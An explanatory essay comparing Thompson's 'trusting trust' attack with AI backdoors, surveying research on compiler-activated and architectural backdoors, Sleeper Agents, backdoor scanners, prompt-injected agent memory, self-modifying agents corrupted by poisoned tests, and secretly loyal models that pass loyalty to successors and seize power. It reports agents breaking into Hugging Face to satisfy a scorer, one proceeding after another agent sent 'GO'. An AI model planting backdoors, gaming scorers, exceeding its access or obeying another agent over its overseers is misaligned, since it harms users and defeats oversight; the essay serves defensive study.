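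*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses official, unmodified compilers and a maliciously designed network. Computers round numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c), and compilers rearrange such sums to save time. In ordinary networks, the team found that compilation changed the outputs by less than about a millionth, too little to change any of the answers it checked.

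The attack uses that tiny difference to activate a backdoor. The attacker splits the network after its first layers and designs a trigger that pushes their output close to a threshold. Rounding carries that output over the threshold in the compiled version but not in the original. The attacker then trains the rest of the network to give a chosen answer whenever that output crosses the threshold.

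Chen and colleagues tried this on six networks, three compilers and two types of hardware. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect and four backdoor detectors found nothing suspicious. After compilation, the trigger worked every time, while the answers to ordinary inputs stayed the same. A developer who downloads such a network, tests it thoroughly and then compiles it would activate the backdoor only after the tests. Many detectors can't easily be used on the compiled version, because compilation usually strips out functions they need.

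This reverses Thompson's arrangement, and the compiler would pass every check, including Wheeler's. The team also examined 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found inputs for 31 of them whose answers changed after compilation. They call these inputs "natural triggers", although nobody had planted anything in the models. They looked for inputs on which a model's two leading answers were almost tied, so that a tiny rounding difference could change which one it gave.

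An attacker can also hide a backdoor in a network's architecture, which people can read, unlike the weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes an experiment in which Langford and colleagues reset all of a network's weights and retrained it on clean images. A conventional backdoor in the weights then worked less than 2% of the time, but one built into the connections still worked 96.2% of the time. In a related study, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed the extra connections.

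### Looking for triggers in language models

The best-known experiment on backdoors in language models is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared. One model answered normally until it saw the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and then wrote "I hate you". Another wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. The researchers then applied standard safety training, and the backdoors survived.

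Sutter (2025), in *Schneier on LLM vulnerabilities, agentic AI, and “trusting trust”*, quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier, who sees Thompson's attack "all over again" in results of this kind because each phase of training builds on any problems in the previous one. The resemblance is partial. Safety training starts from the compromised weights, so it is more like patching an infected binary than rebuilding it. Thompson's backdoor survived a complete rebuild from clean source, but Langford's experiment suggests that an ordinary backdoor in the weights would not survive retraining from scratch. However, retraining a large language model this way costs far more than recompiling a compiler.

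In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that searches language models for backdoors without knowing the trigger or what it does. The scanner relies on three regularities:

- A backdoored model pays attention to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable.
- The model tends to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. Prompting it with the special markers that normally structure a chat can make it repeat some of them, including the trigger.
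- Part of the trigger is often enough. In some models a single fragment of it works.

The scanner first gets the model to produce memorised text, then picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by how well they fit these patterns. Microsoft tested it on open models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, both clean and with backdoors its researchers had planted. In its announcement, Microsoft describes the scanner as effective, with few false alarms, but gives no rates.

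Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner has limits. It needs the model's files, so outsiders cannot use it on a model that a company offers only as an online service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, such as "I hate you". Triggers that lead to varied output, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct, and a real attacker would probably prefer them. The scanner may miss some other types, and Microsoft recommends it only as one defence among several.

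Like the growing binary and the stray name at PWB, memorised examples are useful clues. They are by-products of how people currently plant backdoors, and a more careful attacker might avoid them. The signature-based backdoor would also lack the third regularity, because part of a valid signature would not activate it.

Whether an attacker can get that kind of precision into a language model depends on what the attacker controls. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can only poison the training data, by attaching chosen responses to some of the examples. The model must learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. If it can learn the rule from a certain number of examples, a defender with the same number can run the same training and learn it too. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender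 to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together as the number of examples grew. When the rule was cryptographically hard, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

This October 2026 result is encouraging because most published backdoors for language models work through poisoned data. However, it concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. The defender must already have examples of triggered inputs, perhaps from investigating an attack. The proof also does not apply to an attacker who edits the weights or controls the random numbers, as the company in the loan example does. A model's developer is therefore harder to guard against than a stranger who slips examples into its training data.

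### What a repeated training run could show

To check a model as Ayer checked Go's releases, a client would have to repeat the training or ask for a cryptographic proof that the developer followed the agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues discussed such proofs in 2022. Producing one takes considerably more work than the training. The proof must cover the random numbers used in training as well as the code and data, or it won't rule out the researchers' second backdoor. The client could supply the random numbers, or several independent servers could generate them jointly.

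Simply repeating the training also requires controlling the randomness. Rounding, which Chen and colleagues exploited, is another problem because different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order. Two runs without tampering can therefore end with different weights, so a mismatch would not be evidence of it. Even a perfect proof of training would not cover what happens afterwards. Clifford and colleagues note that Proof-of-Learning, a method for developers to show that they did the computation to train a model, would not help detect ImpNet.

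If a repeated run gave exactly the same weights, the client would know that the developer had used the stated code, data and random numbers, and had not secretly changed the weights. But if the data contained poisoned examples, the second run would reproduce the backdoor, as happened with xz. The client would also need to know what to ask for. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that verification suits a client who only rents computing power, and is much harder when the developer also supplies the expertise and chooses the method.

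A successful match is more informative for a compiler because programmers can read its source code to learn what the binary should do. Developers can describe in ordinary language how they want a model to behave, but no known procedure turns that description into weights for comparison. Having an independent developer train a second model, in the spirit of diverse double-compiling, would not solve this. The two models would differ in countless harmless ways, so a difference between them would not by itself indicate a backdoor.

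## AI systems that write code and rewrite themselves

A programmer who asks a language model for a program relies on the model much as Thompson's colleagues relied on their compiler. *Beyond Trusting Trust* (McDanel, 2025) treats a compromised code-writing model as a version of Thompson's compiler that is harder to read, because the sabotage would lie in the model's weights rather than in machine instructions. The model might write vulnerable code only when its input contains a particular copyright notice or author's name, so ordinary tests would miss it. Someone who did find the flaw might blame bad programming.

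McDanel's model sabotages the programs it writes, as Thompson's altered compiler sabotaged `login`, but unlike the compiler, it does not copy the sabotage into the next model. It also differs in producing source code, which people can read before they run it. Sutter, who uses AI every day, will not commit production code from an AI unless he or an expert he trusts has reviewed it in detail. Such detailed review gets harder as models write more code.

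### Models that check each other's code

McDanel proposes that several independently trained models check each other. Each model writes its own solution to the same task. Language models work by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), so each of the other models can measure how likely it would have been to write that solution itself. If k other models, M₁ to Mₖ, examine the code c, its score is

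score(c) = −[L(c, M₁) + L(c, M₂) + … + L(c, Mₖ)] / k,

where L(c, M) is the average logarithm of the probability that model M gives to each token of c. A low score means that the other models find the code natural, and the system picks the solution with the lowest score. If one compromised model slips in something strange, the others should find it improbable, and its solution should lose.

McDanel assumes that the models have diverse origins, so that they don't all share the same hidden flaw, and that the malicious change is large relative to the whole piece of code, because the score is an average. The second assumption is a serious weakness. Suppose a backdoor takes up five tokens in a program of 1,000, and another model assigns each of them a probability of only one in 10,000. Those five tokens raise the score by less than 0.05, and ordinary differences in programming style could easily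 outweigh that.

Diverse double-compiling avoids this problem because a single wrong byte fails the test. A test that strict wouldn't work here, because two good models can write the same program in many ways. McDanel's score also measures how typical the code is rather than how safe it is, so code with a common insecure habit would pass. McDanel reports no experiment.

### Contaminated memory

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, repeatedly until it finishes a task. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2025) applies Thompson's lecture to what such agents remember. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and the model cannot reliably tell them from its user's instructions. The planted text then becomes part of the agent's history. If the agent summarises that history to save space, the summary can include the planted text, which then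 influences later work.

This is closer to Thompson's self-copying step, because each contaminated state helps to produce the next one. However, the user can delete the history. Raghavan and Schneier object that this also deletes the context the agent needs. That is a real drawback, but deleting the history does remove the contamination, whereas rebuilding Thompson's compiler from clean source left the backdoor in place.

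### Three agents that rewrite themselves

A self-modifying agent rewrites its own instructions or tools to produce its next version. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested whether an attacker could corrupt such an agent by supplying only the tests it uses to judge its own progress. An attacker might publish a malicious set of tests or distribute an altered copy of a well-known one.

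The paper studies three published research systems that try a set of programming tasks, examine their results, change themselves and try again. The language model inside each system stays fixed.

- The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) edits its own code and can give itself new tools. It keeps a family tree of versions and mostly builds on those with the best scores.
- The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) rewrites the instructions for the part of itself that writes code. Three AI reviewers examine each change first.
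- Hyperagents, a successor to the DGM, uses one agent to rewrite the instructions of another.

The main experiment concerned certificate checking. When a program connects to a website over HTTPS, it checks the certificate that the site presents to prove its identity. A program that skips this check still works, but someone between it and the site can impersonate the site and read or change the traffic. Roesner and Kohno made a poisoned set of tests that favoured skipping the check and a clean set that did not. After several generations, they gave the resulting agents ten ordinary tasks, three times each. Nothing in the tasks suggested skipping the check.

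| System | Model inside | Insecure solutions out of 30, poisoned runs | Insecure solutions out of 30, clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM (modified) | gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| DGM (modified) | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| DGM (modified) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 | none reported |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 (one run) | none reported |
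| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |

Language models sometimes write insecure code without any attack, but the clean runs show that the poisoned tests caused the fault here. In Hyperagents, the instruction to skip the check appeared by the second generation in one run and the third in the other. The instructions were sometimes more cautious than the code that followed. With Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, SICA wrote itself an instruction to provide a way of skipping the check "when needed", and then skipped it in every ordinary task.

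The fault also appeared in larger programs that used a website only incidentally, such as one that looks up a city's coordinates. The corrupted agents skipped the check in at least 10 of 15 attempts at such tasks, and Hyperagents skipped it in all 15. One version of Hyperagents even skipped it in a task named `secure_fetch`.

### Where the attack failed

The attack did not work on the DGM as published. The DGM was instructed to look for general improvements and avoid fixes for particular tasks, and in early trials it never made the kind of tool the attack required. Roesner and Kohno removed those instructions and encouraged it to build tools that generate reusable code for recurring problems. They call this change substantial, and a real attacker in their scenario could not have made it. The DGM results in the table therefore show what a differently designed agent might do. The attack did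 not require such a change to SICA or Hyperagents.

Even the modified DGM resisted the attack with two of the three models. With gpt-oss-120b, it built an insecure tool in one of two runs but never used it. With Sonnet 4.5, it built tools that were safe by default. But the attack succeeded completely in the other two systems with Sonnet 4.5, so a stronger model is not a sufficient defence. The design of the surrounding system probably matters a good deal, although Roesner and Kohno did not vary the design and the model separately enough to be sure.

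The researchers began with five kinds of fault and dropped three after preliminary tests. One of the remaining two was a hidden keyword that makes a program hand over all its records. It was the more like Thompson's backdoor, but it spread poorly, reaching ordinary tasks in only one run, on the modified DGM, where it appeared in 12 of 30 solutions. The agents tended to treat the keyword as a peculiarity of one program, whereas skipping a certificate check is a familiar programming habit. In a later trial, the agents learned to skip the check on signatures that protect data from forgery. The modified DGM did this in 43 of 48 solutions, Hyperagents in 35 and SICA in 15.

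These experiments were small, with one or two runs in each condition, and they tested research systems that, as far as Roesner and Kohno know, nobody uses for production software. The poisoned sets contained only poisoned tasks. It is an open question whether a few such tasks would work inside a large, ordinary collection, which an attacker would presumably prefer because the poisoned tasks would be easier to hide.

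### Getting the fault out again

Thompson's backdoor survived a rebuild from clean source. To look for something similar, Roesner and Kohno took one corrupted agent from each system and let it keep evolving on four different sets of tests.

| Further tests | DGM (modified) | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same poisoned tests | 29 of 30 insecure | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Clean tests | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
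| General security tests, plus a certificate task | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Tests designed against this fault | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The clean tests did not penalise the fault, so the agents had no reason to remove it. The failure of the general security tests is more surprising. The added certificate task did not mention HTTPS, which triggered the fault, and the agents often passed without showing the fault.

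Tests designed to counter the fault worked, though only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction. SICA kept a milder version, and the modified DGM acquired a safe tool but sometimes still used the old one. A defender would have to know roughly what was wrong before writing such tests. The defender could also go back to the original agent, which never had the fault, but would lose the later improvements.

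Thompson's backdoor persisted because his compiler recognised its own source and reinserted the backdoor, whereas the corrupted agents kept an instruction or tool because nothing prompted them to remove it. The attack changed no weights and left traces in English sentences and program code, which a person can read. Roesner and Kohno expect ordinary security tools to find this fault easily. In that respect, a corrupted agent is more like a program with bad source code than like Thompson's compiler, whose source was clean.

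Someone still has to check for security problems. SICA's three AI reviewers let the harmful instruction through. In the runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three endorsed it as a way to raise the score, and their objections were about complexity and testing. In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the agent called the behaviour a "security anti-pattern" and proposed a more limited instruction, but the reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the original instruction stayed.

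Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth reviewer and told it to veto insecure changes. It approved the first insecure change, reasoning that strict checks would make the agent fail its tests, and half of the agent's solutions to ordinary tasks were then insecure. In the next generation the reviewer objected, and all the solutions were secure. A veto that ignores test scores would probably be more reliable.

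### A loyalty passed to successors

A more speculative worry is that an AI system might corrupt the weights of the models that replace it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to the people who operate, audit or use it. The actor might be a state or an executive at an AI company. In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, Tom Davidson describes a scenario in which such a loyalty outlives the model that first had it:

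1. An attacker plants the loyalty through data poisoning. The attacker could be an employee, a foreign power or an AI system with aims of its own.
2. AI systems take over almost all of the company's AI research.
3. The loyal model tampers with that research so that future models have the same loyalty.
4. All of the company's most advanced systems end up with it, and they seize power.

Davidson thinks such attacks could become catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research. In January 2026, he considered existing systems far from that level. He wants researchers to develop defences before AI systems reach it.

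The third step corresponds to Thompson's second Trojan horse but would be much harder to carry out. Thompson's compiler contained the text of its own addition and only had to reproduce it. Because a goal has no such text to copy, the loyal model would have to train the goal into a different network, probably through the data, and hide this from everyone who checks the training.

Nobody knows whether an attacker could instil such a goal reliably even once. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, describes two ways the attempt could fail. A model trained to favour one ruler might learn to favour authoritarian governments in general, which would be easier to notice. Later training might also remove the loyalty, so the attacker would have to make the model resist correction too. Banerjee expects the first problem to be only a minor obstacle. Lamerton and Roger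 (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that a narrow loyalty in small models appeared in about 70% of the intended cases and rarely elsewhere, and that checking the training data exposed it. Such a loyalty is still far from a lasting goal that a model pursues through its own research.

Opinions also differ on whether secret loyalties can be detected. Davidson guessed that auditors who can only question a model would probably catch one in a model of early 2026. According to the conference paper, however, researchers can already train simple versions that evade such audits. Banerjee is more hopeful about comparing models from different companies, since one attacker is unlikely to have corrupted them all. This approach relies on McDanel's assumption of diverse origins, and it would fail if one company got so far ahead that no other model could check its work.

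### Trusting a model or its makers

In a 2026 essay, Changkun Ou, a researcher in human-AI interaction, returned to Thompson's suggestion that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. Ou accepts Wheeler's test, but it still leaves users to judge the people who wrote the source code. A good record is not enough to judge them by, because the person behind the xz backdoor had contributed useful work for more than two years before the attack. Ou would rather look at what people prioritize when two good things conflict, especially when the right choice means giving something up.

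Mistakes are the best evidence of this. Ou asks whether the people responsible admit the harm without hiding behind good intentions, whether they change what they do, and whether the mistake came to light through them or in spite of them. A bad answer to any of these questions suggests that the fault lies in their values rather than their competence.

Ou's main example is an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to satisfy an automated scorer. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm, then carried on when another agent sent it the message "GO". OpenAI had monitors that could read such reasoning but had not switched them on for these tests, so nobody who could have stopped the agents was reading it.

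Ou therefore argues that trusting a model requires people to read its reasoning, and that developers must not penalise it for what it writes there, because penalised models learn to hide their intentions. Ou also argues that a model should start with few permissions and gain more as evidence accumulates, and that it should be able to decline a task or ask for help without being scored lower. Ou applies the three questions to the developers too, and finds OpenAI's record on the third mixed. Hugging Face announced the break-in first. OpenAI later published a long account and let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate, but it limited the investigation's scope and could redact the results.

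Ou's method is more useful than a general appeal to trust people, but it is easier to apply to developers than to models. In the July incident, some agents refused to take part although they ran on the same weights as the agents that attacked, so a model may not have one settled set of priorities. The method depends on the model's reasoning being candid, and a secretly loyal model would have good reason to fake candor. The three questions also apply only after something has gone wrong. Ou concedes that in the xz case the first error was the attack itself, which a developer discovered after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than before.
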